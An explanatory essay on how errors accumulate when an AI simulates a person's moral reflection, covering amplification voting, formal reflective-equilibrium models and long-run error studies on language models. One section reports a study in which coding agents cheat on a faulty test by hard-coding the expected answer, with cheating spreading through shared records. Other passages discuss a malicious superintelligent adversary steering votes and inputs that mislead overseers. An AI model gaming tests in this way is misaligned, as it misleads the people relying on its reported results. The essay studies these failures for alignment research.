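Voting can also remove real variation in the person's own judgment. Suppose the real Nadia would accept a certain argument 60% of the time, depending on her mood and what she had read that week. A majority of three perfect copies would accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Yudkowsky's spread would largely disappear at that step, and an AI that voted at every step would be far too confident about what she would finally conclude. Voting can reduce failures in the simulation, but it shouldn't be used to settle questions on which the real Nadia could have reached either answer.

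**Private plans.** Deliberation takes many steps, and the agents may have different plans for them. One copy of Nadia might want to start with the history of language revival so that she can later compare successful cases with failures. Another might want to start with a thought experiment. If the group votes for the first proposal, it then depends on the copy who made it, because the others don't know how she planned to make the comparison. If she fails at the next step, nobody can replace her. Christiano's solution is for the agents to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. This requires more of them than recognizing a good proposal.

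The agents also need roughly equal abilities. With three agents, the chance that at least one is an adversary is nearly 3ε. If the adversary is no smarter than the other two, they can compensate for it. A much smarter adversary might never get its own proposal accepted but could still influence the choice between the two good proposals, favoring the one that will cause trouble later. Christiano doubts that any voting scheme would work for a group of two humans and a malicious superintelligence. This problem could arise between rounds if H has to supervise assistants that have become far more capable than H.

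Finally, some inputs may mislead every copy. For these, Christiano has a separate proposal, security amplification, which breaks inputs into pieces so small that no piece can mislead the copy that reads it. A copy of Nadia would hear only a short question about one part of the moving story. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the *Prize for probable problems* for explaining why this is difficult. Simple parts can combine into a system able to carry out any computation, so a malicious input could make the whole system run a harmful procedure without misleading any single copy. Langlois credits William Saunders with the further point that copies who each see very little may find it harder to notice such an input.

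Splitting the work into small pieces can also introduce errors into a model of values. Suppose a story would change the real Nadia's mind only if she heard all of it, and the specified conditions allow her to hear it. Copies of her who each see only a single sentence will miss this change, which is part of the reference trajectory.

### A faulty overseer and a small model

In these calculations, distillation copies the team's failure rate or adds to it, but in practice it could also lower the rate. In 2020 Richard Möhn tested what happens when the overseer, a human with assistants whose answers the model learns to imitate, makes mistakes. He added overseer failures to Christiano and colleagues' implementation of the loop and trained a very small model on easy tasks. The model learned to be more reliable than its overseer.

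Suppose an overseer gives a random wrong answer 5% of the time. The model can't predict when these slips will happen, so the best it can do is give the usual answer, which is right. Distillation then works like a vote among all the training examples. But if the overseer is wrong about every question of a certain kind, the mistake is predictable, and a model that imitates the overseer well will learn it. For example, training would remove Nadia's slips of the pen but preserve a false lesson about old people's testimony.

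Möhn thought the experiment gave few insights. The tasks were easy, the dataset was small, the training was short, and mistakes in the setup made some of the other results useless. Möhn left alignment research the same year with the project unfinished. The result therefore shows that distillation can avoid making an imperfect overseer's failures worse, but not that it does so over many rounds or on questions without clear answers.

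### A million steps without an error

The most impressive demonstration of repair by voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and the model made all of them without a mistake.

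Their system, MAKER, used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and gave each move to a fresh call. The call saw only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, MAKER kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

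1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose a call is wrong once in 1,000 times. Without voting, the chance of making a million moves without an error is effectively zero. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance is 35%, and with a lead of three, which MAKER used, it is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Calls that are wrong a tenth of the time would need a lead of eight.

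These figures assume that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model tended to repeat errors on the same steps. Before the full run, they tested it twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than the one or two steps in a million expected if every step were equally difficult. Some steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to decide.

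MAKER dealt with this by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words) or in the wrong format, and asking the model again. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model had become confused and kept going. The filter did little to lower the average error rate but prevented many of the shared errors. A similar filter might catch a confused copy of Nadia, but it would miss one that gave fluent, concise answers that were wrong about her.

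The puzzle suits voting in several ways that reflection doesn't. Each position has one right move under the given strategy, and two correct answers match exactly. The position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next call. The researchers could also measure p in advance because they knew the right answer to every step, whereas nobody has the right answers to Nadia's later steps.

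Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. On the Towers of Hanoi, a decent model's most common answer is almost always right. But a biased model of Nadia will most often give the wrong answer wherever the bias decides the outcome, and requiring a bigger lead in the vote then makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

Small steps also keep voting practical. If each call handled many moves, two correct calls would still usually agree, but a mistake in any move would spoil the whole answer, and the computation needed for the vote would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. Reflection is hard to divide into such small steps. Two copies of Nadia who reach the same view in an afternoon will describe it in different words, so the vote needs some way to judge whether their answers match, and that judgment can also be wrong.

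Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between following a plan (execution) and coming up with one (insight). MAKER tests only execution. They expect insight to be more open-ended, with some uncertainty at each step that voting can't remove. In early tests, an extended version of the system also divided problems into parts and voted on the division, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. This is closer to HCH, but multiplication still has checkable answers.

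### Copies that influence one another

In MAKER, each call voted without access to the other calls' votes. But Christiano's agents talk before they vote, and the copies in HCH pass their work up and down the tree. If a failure in one copy makes others more likely to fail, the formula 3ε² − 2ε³ no longer applies, because it assumes that failures are independent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. They could submit honest work that failed the faulty test, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the answer the test required.

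Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. Suppose three agents cheat at these rates and the majority decides the result. If they worked separately, a majority would cheat 1.4% of the time. If they worked in turn with a shared record, a majority would cheat about 10% of the time, more often than a single agent working alone.

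In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so the record showed agents both a norm and a method that worked. Similarly, the copies of Nadia might vote down an argument and still use part of it an hour later.

The failures also spread across networks. Vaid planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. *When AI Agents Clash*, reporting on research by Anthropic, describes a related worry that one agent's bad decision can quickly spread through a network because similar models reason in similar ways.

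Discussion can also stop a failure from spreading. In teams where the record didn't label anyone's work as accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. This supports putting the discussion before the vote, as Christiano does, and suggests a question is much harder to reopen once the group has settled it.

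Susceptibility differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments used programming tasks with an obvious temptation, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages are little evidence of how often copies of a person would adopt one another's bad moral arguments. But in both settings, measuring an agent alone can greatly underestimate how often a group of such agents will fail together.

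Isolating agents from earlier conversations gives some protection. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Engineers could have each copy of Nadia write down its answer before seeing any others, and could use separately trained models to make shared errors less likely. A comment on the *Prize for probable problems* also suggests asking the same question in several ways and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning.

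But the copies can't stay isolated for long. They need to talk to agree on a plan that any of them could continue, and a copy that answers part of a question has to pass its conclusion to the copy that asked. Errors can spread through each exchange, including errors that no copy would have made alone.

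## Whether reflection corrects its own errors or locks them in

A long simulation is far more likely to reach the right conclusions if it corrects its mistakes. For Nadia, this depends on whether people whose thinking has gone wrong tend to correct it on their own.

Reflection often corrects its own errors, because people who reach a strange conclusion tend to recheck the argument or hear an objection from a friend. Suppose a modeling error leads the simulated Nadia to conclude, at step 300, that languages stop mattering once everyone shares a common one. She still believes that it would be wrong to destroy the last recordings of a dead language, even if nobody would ever play them. If she notices that the two beliefs conflict, she will probably give up the newer one, which has less support from the rest of her views. She can do this without the real Nadia's help and without knowing that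 she is a simulation.

Repairs like this work best on isolated errors, because they rely on the accurate parts of a mind to correct the inaccurate ones. If the model makes Nadia slightly too indifferent to languages in every judgment she forms, she won't care much about the recordings either, so there will be no contradiction for her to notice.

Christiano relies heavily on self-correction. He expects people, even those with only a short time to think, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face. He was responding to an objection from Yudkowsky, who imagined a neural network that chooses better moves in the board game Go the longer it runs. Engineers could train a second network to produce the first one's later evaluations immediately, then repeat the process. But if running for longer stops helping at some point, so does the repetition, and without an outside score,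 the network's progress can be measured only by its own evaluations. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought that would be enough.

"Good enough" is a weaker standard than matching the reference trajectory. A simulated Nadia who ends at 0.55 might have decent values that differ from the real Nadia's.

### Stopping when nothing seems wrong

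Philosophers call the goal of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together and give no reason for further change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this view holds that a principle or judgment is justified by cohering with the person's other beliefs after reflection and revision, and that people should be willing to revise their beliefs at every level.

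Philosophers usually use "reflective equilibrium" to mean a temporary state that a new argument might disturb, while writers on AI alignment often mean a permanent one that a person would reach after considering every argument. If an AI designed to follow a person's idealized values mistakes a temporary equilibrium for a permanent one, it may take irreversible actions based on it.

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Armstrong objects to the way such a process ends. A person stops reflecting when they no longer feel any urge to change their morality or the rules by which they revise it, so whether they stop depends only on the views they hold at that moment. We hope their original values lead to a good result, but the stopping condition doesn't refer to those values. If the process arrives at a morality that is horrible but coherent, it stops there too.

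Errors make this worse because the process stays in any stable state it reaches, so a random slip into one ends the search early. In Armstrong's example, Nadia is trying to reconcile preserving cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, but dropping one entirely makes the problem easy, and after that "the missing value is unlikely to ever come back". Someone exploring a possible future could also become so enamored of it that they overwrite their objections to it.

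One reader replied that dropping a value leaves a person's morality inconsistent with what it was before, so a careful thinker would compare her present views with her earlier ones, notice the mismatch and fix it. Someone in the same discussion answered that people are easy to seduce and trick, and that the hard part is defining which changes are legitimate. A Nadia who has stopped caring about cultures can remember that she used to care, but she may take the memory as evidence either that she has made a mistake or that she has grown.

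Values can also disappear without any contradiction. The same reader noted, for example, that most Westerners no longer value honoring their ancestors, although doing so is roughly consistent with their other values. Honoring ancestors takes effort, and the dead can't object to being neglected. If Nadia's concern for cultures faded through similar neglect, looking for contradictions wouldn't bring it back.

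### A value that comes and goes

The damage this does depends on how often a lost value returns. In a simplified model, Nadia's concern for cultures is either present or missing, and the real Nadia never loses it. At each step, the simulation drops the concern with probability p if it is present, or recovers it with probability r if it is missing.

If r is zero, a Nadia without the concern is in an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves. With p = 0.001, the concern survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

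If r is above zero, losses and recoveries eventually balance. Let m be the share of simulated runs in which the concern is missing. At each step, a share p(1 − m) of the runs lose it and a share r·m regain it. These are equal when

m = p / (p + r).

With r = 0.01, m is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. For a simulation that starts with the concern, the share missing after t steps is

mₜ = [p / (p + r)] · [1 − (1 − p − r)ᵗ].

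The table uses this formula with p = 0.001.

| Chance of recovery per step | Missing after 100 steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Slow recovery can still help a great deal, as long as it is fast compared with loss. In the bottom row, a lost concern takes 100 steps to return on average, yet the simulation has it 91% of the time. The rows also look much alike at 100 steps, so a test of that length would provide little evidence about which one describes Nadia.

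Suppose Nadia has ten values, each of which behaves in this way independently of the others. With no recovery, she keeps between three and four of them after 1,000 steps on average, and the chance that she keeps all ten is about 1 in 22,000. With r = 0.01, she has about nine on average and all ten 39% of the time. An AI that took its goal from what she valued at step 1,000 would therefore probably miss something even with recovery. It would do better to use what she valued over the last few thousand steps.

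These figures assume that Nadia keeps reflecting for a fixed time. Suppose instead that she stops as soon as her views satisfy her, as in Armstrong's argument. While she holds both values, she has a probability of only 0.0005 per step of finding a satisfying balance, because balancing them is difficult. If she has lost her concern for cultures, she has little left to reconcile, and her probability of being satisfied is 0.01 per step. The values of p and r remain 0.001 and 0.01.

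While she has both values, she is twice as likely to lose one as to settle, so she settles first with probability 1/3. Once she has lost the concern, she is as likely to stop as to recover it. The probability x that she finishes with both values is therefore

x = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2)x,

which gives x = 1/2. Half the runs end without the concern, although it would be missing only 9% of the time if she kept thinking. The stopping rule makes temporary losses permanent because it is most likely to apply when something is missing.

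If the real Nadia sometimes lost the concern too, an accurate simulation would lose and recover it as often as she did.

### Several endpoints, or none

Nobody has shown that a given person's moral views would settle if they had unlimited time to reflect. Where the views settled might depend on the order in which the person heard the arguments. The views might also never settle, and keep changing as the person returned to arguments they had already considered. Some judgments depend on what other people think. There is no right side of the road to drive on until people agree on one, and parts of morality may be similar. In CEV, where simulated people reflect together, a small error could lead a whole society to adopt a different convention, which each member would then have good reason to keep.

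If there are several endpoints, asking the people at each one won't show which is correct. The Nadia who ends up protecting cultures and the Nadia who ends up valuing only freedom both approve of their own conclusions, and each can explain where the other went wrong.

If reflection has no endpoint, the AI has to take its goal from an arbitrary moment or aim for something other than an endpoint. Some of Armstrong's readers preferred the second option. One argued that societies have never reached a final set of values, so perhaps we should ask what kind of process we want our values to go through rather than where it should end. A single wrong endpoint would then matter less, but an error in simulating the process could still lead to values the real people would not have reached.

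### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers described reflective equilibrium for decades without saying exactly how the adjustments work. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the idea into a model a computer can run. The model has a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, together with their negations, and a fixed set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may contradict one another in less obvious ways. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, along with everything that follows from them.

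Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments C and theory T is:

- Account, A, is higher the better the theory's implications match the commitments.
- Systematicity, S, is higher when a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness, F, is higher the more of the initial commitments the person still holds. New commitments carry no penalty.

Each measure has the form 1 − x², where x is zero if there is no shortfall. The overall score is a weighted sum, which in the main examples is

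Z = 0.35·A + 0.55·S + 0.10·F.

The person picks the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that score highest with that theory. She repeats these two steps until she reaches a fixed point, where neither step changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues use abstract sentences, but one of their examples fits Nadia's problem if we give its sentences concrete meanings. She starts with five judgments and no principle, and the two available principles are incompatible.

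| Nadia's initial judgments | "Freedom comes first" | "Preserving cultures comes first" |
|---|---|---|
| Adults may marry outside their community | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| Adults may leave their community without penalty | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
| Nobody may destroy a community's recordings of its language | Implies it | Implies it |
| A community may require its children to learn its language | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
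| The state should pay for schools in dying languages | Leaves it open | Implies it |

Her five judgments are consistent, but no single principle covers them all. At the first step, two theories tie for the best score. One consists of the preservation principle plus the judgment about marriage, and the other of the freedom principle plus the judgment about schools. The model picks one at random.

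Suppose the random pick is preservation. In the second step, Nadia adjusts her commitments to the theory and now holds that adults may not leave without penalty, the opposite of what she believed at the start. In the third, she finds that the theory is neater without the separate judgment about marriage, and in the fourth she drops that judgment. Two more steps change nothing, so she stops. If the pick had gone the other way, she would have ended up rejecting the language requirement.

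This is a small example of Armstrong's worry. The final state scores 0.99, while keeping all five judgments as separate principles would have scored only 0.82 under the model's formulas. Dropping one side of the conflict is therefore easier, and once Nadia has done it, she has no reason to go back. The model has one protection missing from Armstrong's description, because faithfulness keeps her initial commitments in the score to the end. Its weight of 0.10 is too low to save her judgments here. A higher weight would protect her values better, but it would also protect any false commitment the simulation gave her at the start.

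The process must eventually stop. The person keeps her current theory or commitments when they tie for best, so every change raises the score and she can never return to a state she has left. Because the sentence pool is finite, there are only finitely many states she can pass through.

The proof works for any initial commitments, including wrong ones. If the simulation starts Nadia with the belief that her grandmother hated the old language, she will still reach a fixed point. An engineer who sees that her views have stopped changing can tell that they are stable, but not whether they are hers. The rise in the score along the way doesn't show this either, because it measures progress from her starting point by the model's standards.

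Beisbart and colleagues also checked how often the process finds the best available state, or global optimum. It can miss this state because it never changes theory and commitments at the same time. In 500 runs from random initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points were global optima. In another 500 runs with randomly varied weights, 88% were. But each optimum is the best state relative to the commitments the run started with, so a simulation with faulty initial commitments can find the global optimum and still reach wrong conclusions.

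### Do different starts lead to the same place?

Later simulations of the same model compared endpoints directly. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences and their negations, with two random sets of initial commitments for each set of arguments. The comparison included only endpoints that were global optima with a perfect match between theory and commitments.

About half of the 26,000 starts reached at least one such endpoint. Of these, 77% reached the same endpoint every time, while the rest could reach different endpoints depending on random choices between tied options. In 2,444 pairs, each start always led to a single endpoint, and in 27% of those pairs both starts led to the same one.

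Reflection brought the pairs closer overall. Only 7% began with compatible commitments, meaning that one person could hold both sets without contradiction, but 31% ended with them. However, 17% of the pairs that began compatible became incompatible. This usually happened because the only theories that would have suited both people were unattractively complicated, so each person chose a neater theory that conflicted with the other's.

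A further test covered all 2,186 possible starts for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different places. An average of about forty starts therefore shared each endpoint, which favors self-correction. If an error in the model of Nadia leaves her among the starts that lead to her true endpoint, reflection removes the error completely. If the error moves her into a neighboring group, reflection carries her to a different endpoint, and more reflection doesn't change that. In terms of growth factors, a small difference vanishes unless it crosses the edge of a group, where it becomes large.

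The endpoints were few but dissimilar. In all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in another, so whether a given sentence survived depended on the starting point.

A pair of different starts only partly resembles a person and an imperfect model of her. The test is too harsh because the starts were random and usually far apart, whereas a good model of Nadia would start close to her. It is also too easy because both members of each pair followed exactly the same rule without error. In the recurrence's terms, the simulations test a large starting error with ε set to zero. They don't include a rule of change that is slightly wrong at every step, which is probably the main problem with a simulated Nadia. Varying the weights comes closer, but the published figures for those runs measure how often a run found its own best state, not how far the change in weights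 moved the endpoint.

### One case at a time

People rarely have all the relevant sentences in front of them at once. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which cases arrive one by one. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A person's principle consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is the share of a case's features that may differ from the example. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them.

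When the principle and an intuition disagree, the person can move the central example, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case. Once she has decided a case, she never reopens it, and any later change to the principle must be consistent with that decision.

Suppose Nadia judges language requirements by four features: whether the language is dying, whether the community voted for the requirement, whether children also learn the majority language, and whether families can opt out. Her central example is YYYN, which has every feature except the opt-out, and she accepts any requirement that differs from it in at most one feature. Then she considers NYYY, which has every feature except that the language isn't dying. Her intuition is to accept it, but her rule rejects it because it differs from her example in two features.

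She can move her central example to NYYN or to YYYY. Either change lets her accept the new case and still covers her old example. But the two new principles disagree about six other cases, and if she chooses NYYN, she will reject a requirement with all four features. If she had already accepted such a requirement, she couldn't have chosen NYYN. Her final principle can therefore depend on which case she met first, which philosophers call path dependence.

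Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who reflected separately, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. When people started with different principles, their group reached close to ten. Starting everyone with the same principle reduced the number, but people still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases. Each intuition can conflict with the principle, and each conflict forces a choice that limits later choices.

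The groups tended to reach agreement only when their members shared nearly everything: the starting principle, the order of cases, the usual way of resolving conflicts, the number of intuitions, and a ranking of which features mattered most. Even then, a little randomness in how members resolved conflicts could lead them to disagree. Agreement was more likely when the intuitions all pointed to one essential feature, but only if few cases came with intuitions.

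This suggests that a perfect copy of Nadia's starting views would not be enough. But some of the divergence may be part of Yudkowsky's spread. The divergence becomes an error if, for instance, the simulation chooses YYYY nine times out of ten when the real Nadia would choose it half the time.

The model also can't show whether people correct their mistakes, because it doesn't let them reopen a case once they have judged it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imposed this rule to guarantee that everyone reaches an equilibrium. As a result, a case Nadia misjudges on the first day constrains her principle forever. Real people do reopen cases. Allowing this in the model might undo many early errors, or it might keep some people from ever reaching an equilibrium.

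The assumption that people reflect separately may also be unrealistic. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who told each other their principles and decisions would agree much more quickly. Courts do something like this when they follow precedent. But precedent produces agreement on whatever the first court decided, so it could spread an early error as easily as prevent one.

### Small changes get stuck

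In the original model by Beisbart and colleagues, Nadia considers every possible theory before choosing one, which no human does. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original with versions in which each step can change her attitude to only one sentence. They ran 576,000 setups, covering 200 sets of arguments, 36 combinations of weights, and two ways of calculating the scores.

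When each step could search all the options, 73% to 76% of the fixed points were global optima, compared with 33% to 45% when a step could change only one sentence. With one-sentence changes, the share also fell as the number of sentences grew, while with a full search it stayed about level.

Someone who looks for the highest hill in fog by always walking uphill can get stuck on a lower one, and reflection can get stuck in the same way. Moving from one good set of views to a better one may require several changes together, each of which makes things worse on its own. Nadia might need to give up a principle, a judgment and a factual assumption all at once. If she can change only one of them, every available move lowers her score, so she stays where she is.

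An afternoon of reflection is probably closer to the small-step versions than to the full search. These tests used only six to nine sentences and their negations, and Nadia's topic involves far more. Freivogel and Cacean warn in their *Summary* against extrapolating to larger pools. They also drew no general conclusion about which version was best, because each version's performance varied so much with the weights and the starting conditions. With some weights, one of the small-step versions found global optima as often as the full search did.

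All the versions were good at removing contradictions, and most runs ended in a consistent state. But a run could remove its contradictions and still miss the best available state, so noticing contradictions, the mechanism that seemed most promising for Nadia, solves only part of the problem.

The real Nadia can also get stuck, but a simulation of her may get stuck somewhere else. Small-step reflection has many places to stop, so a small displacement is more likely to change where the reflection stops.

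### Making values harder to lose

Armstrong lists four broad kinds of remedy. Designers could reduce the errors in the extrapolation, specify most of the values in advance, keep the result close to the starting point, or work out what bad endpoints have in common and avoid those.

In the versions of the formal models by Freivogel and Cacean that use simple linear scores, the outcome depends sharply on whether faithfulness or account has more weight. If faithfulness has more weight, the person keeps all her initial commitments. If account has more weight, she ends with a theory that fits her commitments perfectly, though she may have dropped some of the initial ones. A simulation that slightly misjudged how attached Nadia is to her present views could therefore produce the wrong result. And if Nadia never gives up an initial commitment, she can't correct the mistakes she started with, which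 was much of the reason for having her reflect.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested a rule that resolving a contradiction must never make a person's morality less complex. That would stop Nadia from solving her problem by forgetting half of it. Armstrong had previously proposed a similar requirement, that the final values be about as complex as human values are expected to be. But another reader pointed out that some simplifications are improvements. If a person who applies different moral rules to different races starts treating everyone alike, their morality becomes both simpler and more consistent, yet a ban on simplification would forbid the change.

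The *Summary* by Freivogel and Cacean suggests letting the process go back and try other branches when it reaches a dead end. The AI could use this idea as a check without changing what the simulated Nadia is allowed to do. Whenever a run dropped a major value, the AI would rerun the simulation from a point before the loss, perhaps reordering the arguments where the specified conditions allowed it. If Nadia lost her concern for cultures in one run out of twenty, the loss would look like an accident, and the AI should hesitate to build a goal on it. If she lost it in all twenty, then probably either her reflection really leads there or the model has never given the concern enough weight. More runs of the same model couldn't show which.

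## What happens to errors in long runs of language models

A simulated Nadia would probably run on a language model, which writes out one thought after another and reads back what it has already written. Researchers have followed such models through tens or hundreds of steps. Most of the tasks have a right answer, so researchers can find the exact step where a run goes wrong. A few studies put models through long discussions of moral or political questions, which resemble reflection more closely but have no agreed answers to check against.

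### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out good plans badly. They removed the planning by having the model repeat one procedure. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number in a dictionary in the prompt and add it to a running total. The dictionary paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and later turns were meant to be no harder than the first.

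They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

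If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain per step allows a much longer run. The formula assumes that p stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the runs went on. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so the fall didn't come from counting old mistakes again. In the terms of the recurrence, the task itself carries an existing error forward unchanged (L = 1), and ε grew.

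### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The decline might come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. One likely cause is that language models are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

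Larger models could handle long runs but were still affected by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar effect in long written answers by changing whether a model's earlier statements were correct. The correctness of the whole earlier text mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten statements, so a few correct steps in a row may not undo the effect of earlier errors.

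A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of an error at each step is 1%, plus b times the share of earlier steps that went wrong. In the long run, that share s settles where s = 0.01 + b·s, or

s = 0.01 / (1 − b).

With b = 0.5 the error rate only doubles, to 2%. With b = 0.9 it rises slowly to 10%. The average share of wrong steps is about 4% after 100 steps and 5% after 1,000. In that case, an engineer who measured the error rate over the first few steps would underestimate its final value tenfold.

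For Nadia, the errors would be thoughts the model gives her that she wouldn't have had. If the transcript shows her accepting three weak arguments, she now looks like someone who accepts them, so the model becomes more likely to have her accept a fourth.

### What reasoning first changes

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. These models learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked on each new turn almost independently, and their reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers.

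Gemma 3 12B, which didn't reason before answering, also lasted longer when its context included only the most recent turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of room in their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Each step of the addition task needs only the running total, but Nadia's next thought depends on both her current view and her reasons for holding it. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows what can happen when a model loses such a record. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 99% accuracy per call, only about 14% of runs would succeed. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer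 were correct, but another 71 never produced one, some because the researchers aborted them. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate collapsed. Removing it had done no harm in the addition task and may have helped. A simulation of Nadia would need to keep her earlier reasoning, even though that text also carries her mistakes forward.

Reasoning before answering also protects less well when the earlier mistake is about the same question. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions. The models had to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 competition problems from 2025, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19%, and GPT-5's from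 88% to 82%. Labeling the solution as wrong didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it in structure than attempts made without seeing one.

When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, they got worse, while a majority vote among fresh attempts got better. Reflection is more like this revision than like adding the next number, because Nadia keeps returning to the same question and can see her previous answer. The strongest models declined the least, which is encouraging.

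The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) returned to the same Qwen3 models and found that they could maintain a written counter, which only goes up by one, although they had failed to keep a running total. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tested late-2026 models on writing code for 3D worlds in which each stage triggers the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both run in Claude Code, scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI instead. Neither result isolates self-conditioning, since longer scenes may be harder to build.

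Long runs don't always get worse. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 15 frontier models worked on 77 long command-line tasks, and many runs kept making progress for hours, including some that never fully succeeded. But a failed command usually produces an error message, and Nadia's reflection would produce none. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, models that have only their own judgment to go on don't reliably correct their reasoning, and trying to correct it can make it worse. The survey also reports a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing.

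### Steps that voting can't repair

The MAKER system solved a million-move puzzle by voting on every move, which worked because mistakes on any one move were rare. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the winning strategy. Each call included only the current position, so the model had no way to detect an earlier wrong move, and one uncorrected error ruined the run.

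On this puzzle, most moves almost never went wrong, but on the longer versions a few went wrong more than half the time. Voting on those moves tends to choose the wrong one. The table shows the share of runs that solved the puzzle. "Lookahead" is Pushkin and Abbé's own method.

| Model and pieces per side | Moves | Single calls | Voting on each move | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
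| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
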